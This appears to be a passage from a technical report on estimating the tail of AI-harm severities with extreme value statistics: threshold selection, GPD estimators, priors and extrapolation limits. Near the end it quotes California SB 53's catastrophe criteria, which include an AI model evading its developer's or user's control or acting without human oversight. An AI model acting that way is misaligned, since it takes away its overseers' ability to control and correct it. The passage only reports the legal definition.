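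The Hill plot is for tails with a positive ξ. It shows the Hill estimate of ξ against k, the number of largest events used. The estimate is the average of log(X/u) over those k events, where u is the next largest event. The analyst looks for a flat stretch of the curve, but the curve is often jagged, and the choice of stretch can matter a great deal. Albrecher and Beirlant report a Hill plot for marine liability claims that ranges from 0.8 to 1.1, so whether the estimated mean claim is finite depends on the choice of k.

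The Hill estimator also assumes a pure power law above the threshold, which is the special case of the GPD with σ = ξu. At a threshold of $1 million, the example record would need a σ of $0.8 million to meet this condition, but its σ is $2 million. If severities followed the fitted GPD exactly, the Hill estimate at that threshold would average about 1.28, which implies an infinite mean, even though the true ξ is 0.8. At a threshold of $10 million the estimate would average about 0.86, but only 3.7 harms would be expected above it.

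### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman rule

Automated rules replace the visual judgement with a calculation. The best known comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, who recommended it in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). It has three steps:

1. Take each observed severity in turn as a candidate threshold and fit a pure power law to the events above it.
2. Find the largest vertical gap between the fitted distribution function and that of the data. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
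3. Choose the threshold with the smallest distance.

*Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) explains that the distance between the data and the fitted power law is large when the threshold is too low, because the fit then includes events that don't follow a power law. The distance is also large when the threshold is too high, because so few events remain that chance alone produces it.

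Clauset and colleagues tested the rule on simulated sets of 50,000 observations. They reported that it also works on much smaller sets, and that its accuracy depends mainly on the number of observations in the power-law part. An analyst who has only a few dozen such observations therefore has little assurance that the rule will be accurate.

*Powerlaw* (2013), a paper on software for fitting these tails, points out that the distance also responds weakly to the largest events. In a record of 25 harms, the largest accounts for a step of four percentage points in the distribution function, so making it ten times as large could change the distance from a given fitted curve by at most four points. The software also offers the Anderson–Darling distance, which gives the tail more weight, but the paper warns that using it can discard too much of the data.

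Another problem is that the rule tests for a pure power law. If the tail is a GPD like the one in the example record, the rule tends to give a threshold high enough that the tail above it is close to a power law, even though a GPD would fit well from $1 million. Belzile and Davison cite theoretical work that also found the rule's thresholds tend to be too high. An analyst with fewer than 50 exceedances can't spare the events that a higher threshold discards.

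### Sequential goodness-of-fit tests

Another approach is to test whether the GPD fits at each candidate threshold and take the lowest one that passes. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the GPD were correct. Each additional test adds another chance of error. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, tested ten thresholds on simulated data that followed a GPD exactly. Without correction for multiple testing, they wrongly rejected at least one threshold two to three times as often as intended.

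Their procedure orders the thresholds from lowest to highest, calculates an Anderson–Darling p-value at each, and then applies a stopping rule to the whole sequence. The rule they prefer, ForwardStop, rejects the first m thresholds, where m is the largest number for which

−(1/m) × [log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₘ)] ≤ α

The analyst sets α in advance, usually at 0.05, as the intended limit on the expected share of rejections that are mistaken. Suppose the p-values at four thresholds are 0.01, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.50. An analyst who stops at the first p-value above 0.05 would choose the second threshold, even though the third fits badly. The ForwardStop averages are 0.010, 0.047, 0.034 and 0.199, so the rule rejects the first three thresholds and selects the fourth.

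Bader and colleagues tested ForwardStop on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 values each, in which only the upper 500 values came from a GPD. The correct threshold was the 34th of 50 candidates, so a method had to reject the 33 lower ones to reach it. ForwardStop made a median of 33 rejections, compared with 29 for uncorrected testing and 22 for StrongStop, a stricter rule that limits the chance of even one mistaken rejection. ForwardStop also gave the least biased estimates.

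The method needs far more data than AI harm records are likely to provide. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for 98% of lognormal samples of 400 values, but for only 13% of samples of 50. So with fewer than 50 exceedances, the method will often accept the lowest candidate threshold because the test can't detect a misfit.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about ForwardStop. Its guarantee requires independent tests, but tests at neighbouring thresholds reuse the same events. Bader and colleagues found that it controlled errors reasonably well anyway. Belzile and Davison advise against it because it led to lower thresholds in their simulations. Their uncorrected tests started from the highest threshold and worked down, which may explain the difference.

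### Resampling and threshold uncertainty

Murphy and colleagues measure the fit on resampled data, so that their method penalises thresholds with too few events as well as those with a poor fit. For each candidate threshold, the analyst does the following:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the observed excesses, with replacement.
2. Fit a GPD to this sample and compare its quantiles with the sample's own at 500 evenly spaced probabilities.
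3. Record the average absolute difference, repeat the process 100 times and average the results.

The chosen threshold is the one with the smallest average. In simulations, this choice usually led to better estimates of extreme quantiles than the two leading alternatives tested.

Murphy and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the choice of threshold. Analysts usually select a threshold and then calculate intervals as if it had been known in advance. Murphy and colleagues resample the entire data set 200 times, selecting a new threshold and fitting the GPD each time. From each fit, they simulate 200 samples and refit the GPD to each. The spread of the resulting 40,000 estimates gives an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the threshold and the parameters.

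In simulated sets of 1,000 values, with an average of 279 above the true threshold, 95% intervals that treated the chosen threshold as known contained the true quantile only 79% to 83% of the time. The double resampling raised this to 94% or 95%, with intervals about 50% to 60% wider. For 2,000 values from a normal distribution, whose tail approaches its limiting form very slowly, coverage rose from 51–75% to 76–87%. The wider intervals could not fully correct for the bias, because no threshold within the data was high enough for the limiting form to fit well.

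These tests are also far from the conditions of AI harm data. The smallest of the four main simulated cases had 480 values, and ξ was between −0.05 and 0.1 in all four. Belzile and Davison included heavier tails and compared each method's error in estimating the 99.9th percentile with the error at the best available threshold. The typical error of Murphy and colleagues' method was 1.8 times as large for exponential data and 3.9 times as large for a distribution with a ξ of 1. The sequential test method did about as badly, with errors 2.0 and 4.1 times as large.

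Murphy and colleagues tried seven sets of candidate thresholds on a small record of 154 floods from the River Nidd and always kept nearly all of them. Belzile and Davison applied the same method with a different set of candidates and kept only 30. A record with fewer than 50 harms has few usable candidates, and adding or removing one large harm could easily change which is chosen. Resampling shows some of this instability, but it can only redraw harms already in the record.

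### Averaging over thresholds

An analyst can also average estimates over several thresholds instead of choosing one. One method in Belzile and Davison's review fits a GPD at every candidate threshold, then gives more weight to the fits that better predict each event when it is left out of the data. In their simulations, the weights were often nearly equal, and the average was competitive in every scenario.

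An analyst who averages across thresholds should average the frequencies the fits imply. In the table at the start of this section, equal weights give 0.043 harms a year above $100 million, or one every 23 years. Averaging the waiting times would give 166 years, because the fit with the lightest tail would dominate. Averaging ξ doesn't work either, since each ξ belongs with its own σ and threshold. The average frequency still depends heavily on which thresholds the analyst includes. The $250,000 fit contributes 60% of it, and dropping that fit changes the estimate to one every 44 years.

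Averaging does help with the more basic problem that an analyst may choose the threshold after seeing the results. A standard 95% interval assumes that the choice of threshold didn't depend on the data. Suppose each of four intervals has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value. If the analyst reports whichever has the highest lower limit, the chance of such an error can be as high as 10%, even though the interval is still labelled 95%. An analyst who wants a reassuring result can make the opposite error by choosing the lowest interval.

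The simulations by Murphy and colleagues show that a weaker form of this problem affects honest analysts too, because an automated rule also selects the threshold from the data. The analyst can fix the rule and the candidate thresholds before estimating any catastrophe frequency, repeat the selection in each resample, and publish the results at every threshold, but these steps don't protect against an analyst who chooses the rule for the answer it gives.

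### Rounding, media cut-offs and mixed harms

News reports often give losses as round numbers. If six harms are reported as exactly $5 million, raising the threshold from just below $5 million to $5 million removes all six from the fit at once. Placing thresholds between common round numbers avoids this problem. A more thorough solution is to treat a reported $5 million as a range, such as $4.5 million to $5.5 million, and fit the model using the likelihood for interval-censored data.

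In Belzile and Davison's simulations, rounding had little effect on most methods but strongly affected Bader and colleagues' sequential tests, which compute p-values using simulated data that are not rounded. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* found that grouping values into equal-width bins made the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman rule set the threshold slightly too low.

Media cut-offs are harder to recognise. If journalists rarely cover AI frauds below $1 million, the record will contain few smaller harms, and the sudden increase at $1 million can look like the start of the tail. Many automated methods also tend to return the lowest threshold they can, which would be close to the cut-off. The Nidd record similarly includes only flows above 65 cubic metres per second, and Murphy and colleagues selected a threshold of 67.1. They suggest that the original cut-off may have been too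 high, but they can't check this because the record contains no smaller floods. Reinsurers face the same problem because they often don't see claims below the amount the insurer keeps. Albrecher and Beirlant note that these commercial limits need not be good statistical thresholds. For AI harms, an analyst could compare news data with a source that records smaller losses, such as insurance claims.

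A gradual reporting bias can be impossible to detect from the record alone. In the earlier example of this bias, the recorded tail was still a power law, but its ξ was 1.05 instead of 0.8. Every stability plot could look good and every test could pass, because the GPD fits the recorded harms.

Mixing types of harm causes a different problem. Suppose 90% of harms above $1 million are frauds with an exponential tail, and 10% are system failures with a ξ of 0.8. Both have a σ of $2 million. Frauds make up most of the harms above any level up to about $9 million, and system failures make up most of those above any higher level. But a record of 25 harms above $1 million would contain an average of only 0.8 above $9 million. The fit would therefore mostly describe fraud, even though the frequency of catastrophes would depend almost entirely on system failures.

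Tests are poor at detecting such mixtures. Bader and colleagues simulated an equal mixture of two GPDs, one with a ξ of 0 and the other with a ξ of 0.4. With 50 values, the Anderson–Darling test rejected a single GPD in 6.5% of samples, which is no better than its false alarm rate. With 400 values, it rejected a single GPD in only 11%. Fitting each type of harm separately would avoid the mixture but divide an already small record. In this example, that would leave two or three system failures from which to estimate the tail that matters most.

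### The error in treating the GPD as exact

After choosing a threshold, analysts usually treat the GPD as the true distribution above it. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, a 2025 Winter Simulation Conference paper, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues examined how much error this can cause. They calculated how many observations an analyst needs to estimate a small probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence. They compared GPD fits with counting the share of observations above the level of interest.

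Estimating an event's probability p by counting requires roughly 480/p observations, or 480 million for a one-in-a-million event. Counting needed fewer observations than fitting a tail for probabilities down to about one in a million, even when the data came from an exact GPD with a ξ of 0.5.

The results were worse when the data only approached a GPD in the limit. For one such distribution, the team tried a wide range of thresholds and more than a billion observations, but the fitted estimate at a probability of about one in a million was still not within 10% of the true value. More data reduces random error but does not remove the error from the GPD approximation at a fixed threshold.

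The comparison depends partly on the estimators. Ahn and colleagues used a version of the Hill estimator for ξ, which can be badly biased for GPD data, as the example record shows. Maximum likelihood might have done better. A 10% error is also a strict standard for catastrophe estimates, where even the right order of magnitude would be useful.

Counting is not a real alternative for AI catastrophes either, because no recorded AI harm is above $50 billion and the estimated probability would be zero. But the result matters for how an analyst reports a fit. The usual interval for ξ accounts for random error and, with double resampling, the choice of threshold. It assumes that a GPD is exactly right above the chosen threshold, and a few dozen harms are too few to test that assumption.

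## Estimating the tail from a few dozen large harms

After choosing a threshold, the analyst has to estimate σ and ξ from the k excesses above it. The choice of estimator would matter little with thousands of exceedances, but with 25, four standard methods give values of ξ from 0.45 to 1.28 for the same harms.

To compare the methods, suppose the harms in the example record have these sizes, in millions of dollars:

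1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5.2, 6, 8, 11, 17, 21, 24, 25

Maximum likelihood, the usual method, gives a σ of 2.0 and a ξ of 0.80 for these amounts. (They match the example record's fit at $1 million, but not the invented fits at higher thresholds.)

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. The GPD's density at an excess y is (1/σ)(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ − 1). Taking logarithms and adding up over all k excesses gives the log-likelihood:

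ℓ(σ, ξ) = −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

When ξ is 0, this becomes −k log σ − Σyᵢ/σ. The method assumes that the excesses are independent and follow a GPD exactly. It does not need a finite mean or variance, so it is suitable for very heavy tails.

No formula gives the best σ and ξ directly, so a computer has to search for them. A method published by Scott Grimshaw in 1993 reduces this to a search over one number, θ = ξ/σ. For any θ, the best ξ is the average of log(1 + θyᵢ), and σ is then ξ/θ. The analyst tries different values of θ and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood. Three values for the example record show how flat the peak is:

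| θ | ξ | σ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.53 | $2.6 million | −62.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | $2.0 million | −62.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.07 | $1.5 million | −62.5 |

The data are only about 1.4 times as probable under the best fit as under either the first tail, which has a finite mean, or the last, which does not.

Software can also get the answer wrong. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) tested several packages on 1,000 simulated data sets averaging 20 exceedances each. Some packages failed to find the maximum of the likelihood, and two returned a suspicious number of estimates at exactly 0. The likelihood also has no maximum if the search allows ξ below −1. Belzile and colleagues consider Grimshaw's method one of the safest. These failures mostly affect tails with an upper limit, but an analyst with 25 harms can easily guard against them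 by running a second program.

### Weighted moments, the Hill estimator and penalties

The method of probability-weighted moments replaces the search with two averages. Let a be the ordinary average of the excesses. Let b be the average after multiplying each excess by a weight that falls evenly from 1 for the smallest to 0 for the largest. Then

ξ = 2 − a/(a − 2b)

In the example record, a is 5.18 and b is 0.82, so ξ is 0.54. Jonathan Hosking and James Wallis studied the method for the GPD in 1987. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they found it more precise than maximum likelihood in small samples when ξ was between 0 and 0.4.

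It is a poor choice if AI harms might have a heavier tail than that. The method assumes that ξ is below 1, because the average a is only meaningful if the true mean is finite. The formula also keeps the estimate below 1 whatever the data, because b is positive and a/(a − 2b) is therefore always greater than 1. Diebolt, Guillou and colleagues (2008), in *Improving Probability-Weighted Moment Methods for the Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, note that the usual large-sample intervals are unavailable once ξ reaches 0.5. They also simulated the closely related distribution for maxima, with a ξ of 1.2 and between 15 and 100 observations. Weighted moments performed badly. Maximum likelihood could return values above 1, but its estimates varied widely even with 100 observations.

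The Hill estimator, which assumes a pure power law, gives ξ = 1.28 for the example record. Its large-sample standard error is ξ/√k, or 0.26, so it appears more precise than maximum likelihood, but the standard error does not include the error that arises if the tail does not follow a power law exactly.

*Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) points out that the Hill estimate also changes if the same amount is added to every loss. Suppose each harm in the record also involved $1 million in legal costs. Adding these costs and raising the threshold to $2 million leaves the excesses unchanged, so the GPD fit is the same. But the Hill estimate falls from 1.28 to 0.90, so whether the estimated mean is finite depends on whether these fixed costs are counted.

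Penalised likelihood keeps the full GPD but makes large values of ξ harder to reach. Stuart Coles and Mark Dixon proposed a penalty in 1999, and *Package {POT}*, the manual for a program that implements it, gives the formula. With the constants that Coles and Dixon suggested, the analyst multiplies the likelihood by

exp(−ξ/(1 − ξ)) for ξ between 0 and 1

The multiplier is 1 when ξ is 0 or less, 0.37 when ξ is 0.5, 0.02 when ξ is 0.8, and 0 when ξ is 1 or more. For the example record, the penalty lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.45.

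Coles and Dixon argued that weighted moments do well in small samples largely because they assume a finite mean. They thought an analyst willing to make that assumption should add it to the likelihood, and their penalised estimates did better in simulations. Diebolt and colleagues replied that a penalised fit cannot return a ξ above 1, and that analysts should try to remove restrictions on ξ because they don't know its true value. That objection is strong for AI harms, because one of the main things an assessor wants to know is whether ξ is above 1. It also applies to the GPD version of weighted moments.

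### Standard errors and intervals for ξ

The intervals in the earlier table of thresholds come from the large-sample standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ, which is (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. With 25 exceedances and an estimated ξ of 0.8, the standard error is 1.8/5 = 0.36, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.5. The tail is nearly exponential at the lower end of this interval and has an infinite mean at the upper end.

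The standard error falls only in proportion to 1/√k. Reducing it to 0.05 would require (1.8/0.05)² = 1,296 exceedances, and collecting that many would take about 260 years at the example record's rate of five a year.

The estimate of σ is also uncertain. Its standard error is σ√(2(1 + ξ)/k), or about $0.76 million here, from the joint formula for both parameters in *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019). The errors in ξ and σ have a correlation of about −0.5, so samples that give too low a ξ tend to give too high a σ. These errors partly cancel for events near the threshold, but the error in ξ dominates far into the tail.

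The interval from 0.1 to 1.5 is unreliable. It assumes that estimates of ξ spread symmetrically around the true value, with a standard error of 0.36 whatever that value is. But the formula gives a larger standard error for heavier tails. If the true ξ were 1.9, the standard error would be 0.58, and an estimate of 0.8 would be less than two standard errors too low. The data therefore don't rule out a ξ of 1.9, which is well outside the interval.

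A profile likelihood interval avoids this problem. For each candidate ξ, the analyst finds the best-fitting σ and records the log-likelihood. The 95% interval contains every ξ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. For the example record, it runs from about 0.2 to 1.9. The lower limit barely moves, but the upper limit rises by 0.4.

Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, tested both kinds of interval on simulated data. They fitted GPDs to the largest 20, 40 or 60 of 1,800 values and estimated the expected maximum of 9,000 values. The upper limit of a symmetric interval was too low about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale reduced this only to 20–30%. Belzile and Davison advise never using such intervals for quantities like this.

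Profile likelihood intervals had good overall coverage, but their upper limits could be too low more than twice as often as intended. A further correction worked well with 60 exceedances. With 20, it made the intervals nearly twice as wide and often wider than necessary. In the simulations where the GPD was exact, ξ was between −0.1 and 0.1, so the results may not carry over to a ξ of 0.8. Nagatsuka and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Efficient likelihood-based inference for the generalized Pareto distribution*, say that interval estimation for the GPD has not been well studied.

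Another option is the bootstrap, which takes the interval from the spread of estimates across resampled data. The ordinary bootstrap only redraws the recorded harms, so it can't show how the estimate would change if the record had included a much larger event. In addition, 36% of resamples leave out the $25 million harm.

A parametric bootstrap draws the new samples from the fitted GPD, so they can include larger harms than any observed. But it treats the fitted ξ of 0.8 as the true value. If the true value is 1.2, the simulated estimates will vary too little. Maximum likelihood also tends to underestimate ξ in small samples, so the refitted values will centre below 0.8. An interval taken directly from their percentiles will be too low and should be adjusted upwards.

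Belzile and Davison describe a version that simulates data under each candidate value and compares likelihoods. They used it to test possible upper limits on the human lifespan, and the results agreed closely with those from profile likelihood. They had 946 lifetimes above one threshold and 415 above another, so this agreement is weak evidence of how the method would perform with only 25 observations.

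### Small-sample bias

Maximum likelihood gives too low a ξ on average in small samples, even if the data follow a GPD exactly. Giles, Feng and Godwin (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, measured this with 50,000 simulated data sets for each combination of ξ and sample size. These are their results for a true ξ of 0.4, converted from percentages:

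| Exceedances | Average estimate of ξ | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.353 | 0.404 |
| 100 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 200 | 0.388 | 0.399 |
| 500 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

The correction subtracts an estimate of the bias, using a formula that simplifies to

bias of ξ ≈ −(1 + ξ)(3 + ξ) / (k(1 + 3ξ))

The simulations had at least 50 observations and a ξ no higher than 0.4. For the example record, the formula gives a bias of −0.08, and correcting for it would raise the estimate from 0.80 to 0.88. This correction extrapolates beyond the simulations in both k and ξ, and the formula is valid only when the estimate is between −1/3 and 1.

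Correcting the bias removes only a small part of the uncertainty. With 50 observations and a true ξ of 0.4, the typical error was about 0.22 before correction and 0.19 after. A bootstrap correction removed slightly more bias but left a typical error of 0.21. In the example record, the correction of 0.08 is less than a quarter of the standard error.

The direction of the bias still matters, because it makes large harms look less likely than they are. Giles and colleagues also fitted 58 US weather disasters that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Their correction raised ξ from 0.74 to 0.80 and lowered σ slightly. The estimated average cost of the worst 5% of these disasters rose from $78 billion to $109 billion. (Their formula, applied directly to the first estimate, raises ξ only to about 0.77, so the published change may be too large.)

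### The effect of a single harm

Removing the $25 million harm from the example record, or adding one of $250 million, changes the estimates of ξ as follows:

| Method | Largest harm removed (24 harms) | Full record (25 harms) | $250 million harm added (26 harms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Probability-weighted moments | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Hill estimator | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
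| Penalised likelihood | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Removing the largest harm has a modest effect, partly because the next largest is $24 million. Adding one harm of $250 million raises the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape parameter by 0.4 and makes the estimated mean infinite. The estimate of σ falls only from $2.0 million to $1.8 million.

Such a harm would not be especially surprising, since the original fit implies about an 8% chance of at least one harm above $250 million in five years. The new estimate of 1.20 is also inside both original 95% intervals. The analyst would have had no reason to call the first estimate wrong, but anyone who had relied on 0.80 alone would have to revise their view of the tail.

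The logarithm in the Hill formula limits how much a single harm can change the estimate. Each harm contributes log(X/u)/k, so making one harm ten times as large adds 2.3/k, or 0.09 when k is 25. With 1,300 exceedances, the same change would add less than 0.002. The two estimators that change least in absolute terms when the new harm is added are not necessarily more accurate, because the Hill estimate was already above 1 and the penalty keeps the other estimate below 1.

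A disaster in Venezuela shows how badly a fit can underestimate the risk of an extreme event that is not in its data. In December 1999, heavy rain in the state of Vargas caused landslides and debris flows that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison recount that a fit to annual rainfall maxima up to 1998 implied that rain that heavy would occur about once in 18 million years. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates.

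When a disaster prompts an analysis, the opposite problem arises. The record ends with its largest event, which biases risk estimates upwards. Belzile and Davison compared an ordinary analysis of the Vargas rainfall with one that allowed for this. They tested whether the median 50-year maximum could be above the 410 millimetres that fell on the worst day. The p-value was 0.095 in the ordinary analysis and 0.019 in the adjusted one, so only the adjusted analysis rejects that possibility at the usual 5% level.

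The same bias could affect an AI assessment that a company or government commissions after a record loss. Dropping that loss would bias the estimate downwards, so the analyst should keep it and model why the data end there. To do this, the analyst has to state how large a harm would have triggered the assessment, which may be hard to establish afterwards.

### Priors on the shape parameter

A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of ξ and σ was before the analyst saw the data. The product is proportional to the posterior distribution, which describes the remaining uncertainty without assuming that k is large or that errors are symmetric. But with few data, the posterior can depend heavily on the prior.

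Suppose an analyst has a normal prior for ξ and approximates the evidence from the example record by an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.36. The posterior mean is then an average of the prior mean and 0.80, each weighted by its precision. The precision is 1 divided by the squared standard deviation for the prior, and 1 divided by the squared standard error for the estimate.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Precision from the prior |
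|---|---|---|---|---|
| no prior | – | 0.80 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.0 to 1.2 | 34% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.0 to 0.7 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 76% |

The two strong priors halve the width of the interval but lead to very different conclusions from the same harms. One interval excludes an infinite mean, while the other is centred near 1, where the mean becomes infinite. In both cases, about three-quarters of the precision comes from the prior. Under the large-sample formula, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 carries as much information as (1.8/0.2)² = 81 exceedances, more than three times the number in the record.

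*Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (Bousquet and Keller, 2017) makes this weight explicit by building each prior as if it came from a stated number of virtual observations. In its example, an expert estimated three percentiles of the annual maximum daily rainfall at a site in Corsica. Bousquet and Keller gave two of their three models priors worth five virtual years, to combine with 29 years of measurements. If an AI assessor reported a prior as "81 virtual harms", readers could much more easily judge how much of the result came from data.

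A penalty on a parameter acts as a prior. *Extremal Random Forests* (2022) shows that penalising the squared distance between ξ and a chosen value gives the same estimate as the peak of the posterior under a normal prior. The Coles–Dixon penalty is equivalent to a prior that rules out an infinite mean. An analyst who uses it should justify that assumption, even if they don't call the fit Bayesian.

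Some priors rule out an infinite mean. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) sets an upper limit below 1 on ξ, which guarantees that its measure of persistence in the tail is finite. Such limits have a practical purpose, because any posterior probability that ξ is 1 or more makes the expected severity of the next exceedance infinite. But the prior excludes an infinite mean regardless of the data, so a finite expected loss from such a model is not evidence that the true mean is finite.

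Other priors favour light tails. *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow* (2022) discusses priors that penalise values of ξ far from 0, with a parameter that sets the strength of the penalty. At a strength of 10, such a prior is close to a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.1, which has a sharp peak at 0 and exponential tails on either side. This prior would move the best estimate of ξ for the example record from 0.80 to about 0.1. It may be a sensible default where tails are usually light, but for AI harms it would largely assume the light tail that the analysis was supposed to test for.

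Climate scientists can often justify an informative prior. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) includes a prior on ξ in its likelihood and notes that fits to annual maximum temperatures often give negative values, which imply an upper limit. Long records from many weather stations support this pattern. There is no comparable collection of fitted tails for AI harms.

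AI assessors would have to rely on analogies or expert judgement. Albrecher and Beirlant report that insurers with sparse data combine them with data on related risks and expert opinion, and sometimes price a risk with no data on it at all. Perrier's *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI. The analyst starts with failure data from a comparable non-AI system, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution such as a GPD. Experts could set both that probability and ξ, then revise them as data arrive. Until then, the estimated tail would depend almost entirely on their judgement, and a single value for ξ would leave out their uncertainty.

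The kind of harm chosen for comparison can affect the tail estimate as much as the data. Marine liability claims seem to have a ξ of around 1, while victim counts in cyber incidents seem to have a heavier tail. Fraud losses, accidents and failures of shared software could each have a different tail, so an analyst needs to explain why the AI harms in question arise through the same mechanism as the harms they are compared with.

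Even a well-chosen comparison doesn't show how strong the prior should be. *Combined Tail Estimation Using Censored Data and Expert Information* (2019) notes that a single expert estimate can't determine how strongly to pull the fit towards it. Several experts would provide a range, but if they all relied on the same few incidents, their agreement would make the prior look more certain than it should be. Using those incidents again in the likelihood would count the same evidence twice.

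## How error grows when the curve is extended past the largest harm

The largest harm in the example record is $25 million, and the fitted curve implies a harm above $25 billion about once in 20,000 years. Raising ξ by one standard error shortens that interval to about 770 years, and lowering it by one standard error lengthens it to 63 million years.

Sampling error in ξ causes that spread. The estimate can also be wrong because the GPD only approximates the tail above the threshold, or because the analyst has chosen the wrong model for harms beyond the data.

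### The extreme-quantile formula

An extreme quantile is the severity x that a random event exceeds with some small probability p. Suppose a record has n events, and k of them are above the threshold u. Under the GPD,

p = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(k/(np))^ξ − 1]

Here np is the average number of events above x in a record of this length. The analyst can calculate it without knowing n, by multiplying the annual frequency of such events by the number of years in the record. For a harm that happens once in 20,000 years, a five-year record gives an np of 5/20,000, or 0.00025. With 25 exceedances, k/(np) is 100,000.

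Far above the threshold, the term raised to the power ξ is much larger than the others, so

log x ≈ log(σ/ξ) + ξ × log(k/(np))

An error in ξ therefore changes log x by roughly that error times log(k/(np)). For the once-in-20,000-years harm, log(k/(np)) is 11.5, so an error of one standard error in ξ (0.36) changes log x by about 4.1, which multiplies or divides x by about 63.

This rule somewhat overstates the change, because a higher ξ also makes σ/ξ smaller. With σ fixed at $2 million, the exact formula gives a once-in-20,000-years harm of $720 million when ξ is 0.44, $25 billion when it is 0.8 and $1.1 trillion when it is 1.16.

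The rule is exact for a simpler estimator that Weissman published in 1978. It assumes a pure power law from the threshold upwards:

x = u × (k/(np))^ξ

Albrecher and Beirlant use nearly the same formula for insurance claims. Much of the theory on how far an analyst can extrapolate concerns this estimator.

### The limit on extrapolation distance

More exceedances reduce the error in ξ in proportion to 1/√k, while a more distant target multiplies that error by log(k/(np)). The quantity that matters is therefore

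log(k/(np)) / √k

*A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles* (Allouche, El Methni and Girard, 2022) builds on a theorem from Laurens de Haan and Ana Ferreira's textbook on extreme value theory. Under the theorem, the relative error of Weissman's estimate approaches a normal distribution as the record grows, with a spread proportional to this ratio. The theorem requires the ratio to approach zero and the threshold to rise fast enough to control bias.

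*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) shows that Weissman's estimate approaches the true value if and only if a nearly identical ratio approaches zero, which "provides a limit for extrapolation". *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) imposes the same condition for records in which some values are only partly known, as when a claim has not yet been settled.

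The condition describes what happens as a record grows without limit, so it gives no exact cut-off for a record of 25 harms. In practice, the ratio should be close to zero. It is already about 0.6 at $25 million, the size of the largest recorded harm, and it reaches 11.5/5, or about 2.3, for the once-in-20,000-years harm.

An analyst would need about 13,000 exceedances to bring the ratio down to 0.1 for the $25 billion target, which would take 2,700 years to collect at five a year. Lowering the threshold reduces the ratio sooner but risks more bias. With the 70 harms above $250,000 from the earlier table of thresholds, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

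Simulations suggest that heavy tails are hard to extrapolate even over short distances. Allouche and colleagues tested eight estimators on samples of 500 values, with targets about as rare as the largest value in the sample (an np of 1 or 0.5). For two of the seven families of distributions, they left out the cases with a ξ of 1 because every estimator's typical error in preliminary tests was at least as large as the true value. The $25 billion target is much further out, with an np of 0.00025.

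### Reasons for choosing distant targets

de Valk (2013), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, notes that the probability of interest usually comes from social and economic considerations, regardless of whether the corresponding quantile can be estimated. In flood protection and offshore engineering, for example, a law or a regulator often sets the maximum allowed failure rate, and engineers then have to estimate the load that corresponds to it.

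California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold instead. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to "more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars" in property damage or loss, according to the codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The casualties can be any mix of deaths and serious injuries.

The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains, a frontier model must have done at least one of the following:

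- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion. A tail fitted to all financial losses from AI therefore covers more events than the law does, and its frequency above $1 billion would probably overestimate how often the law's definition will be met.

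These amounts are policy choices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also analysed an earlier version of the bill, which had the same $1 billion figure but set the casualty figure at more than 100 people. Halving the casualty figure brought the target closer to the data, and how close depends mostly on which harms are attributed to AI. If the largest recorded toll is one death, as in the chatbot cases, a target of just over 50 has an extrapolation ratio of about 50, but the target is inside the range of the data if the Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as AI harms.

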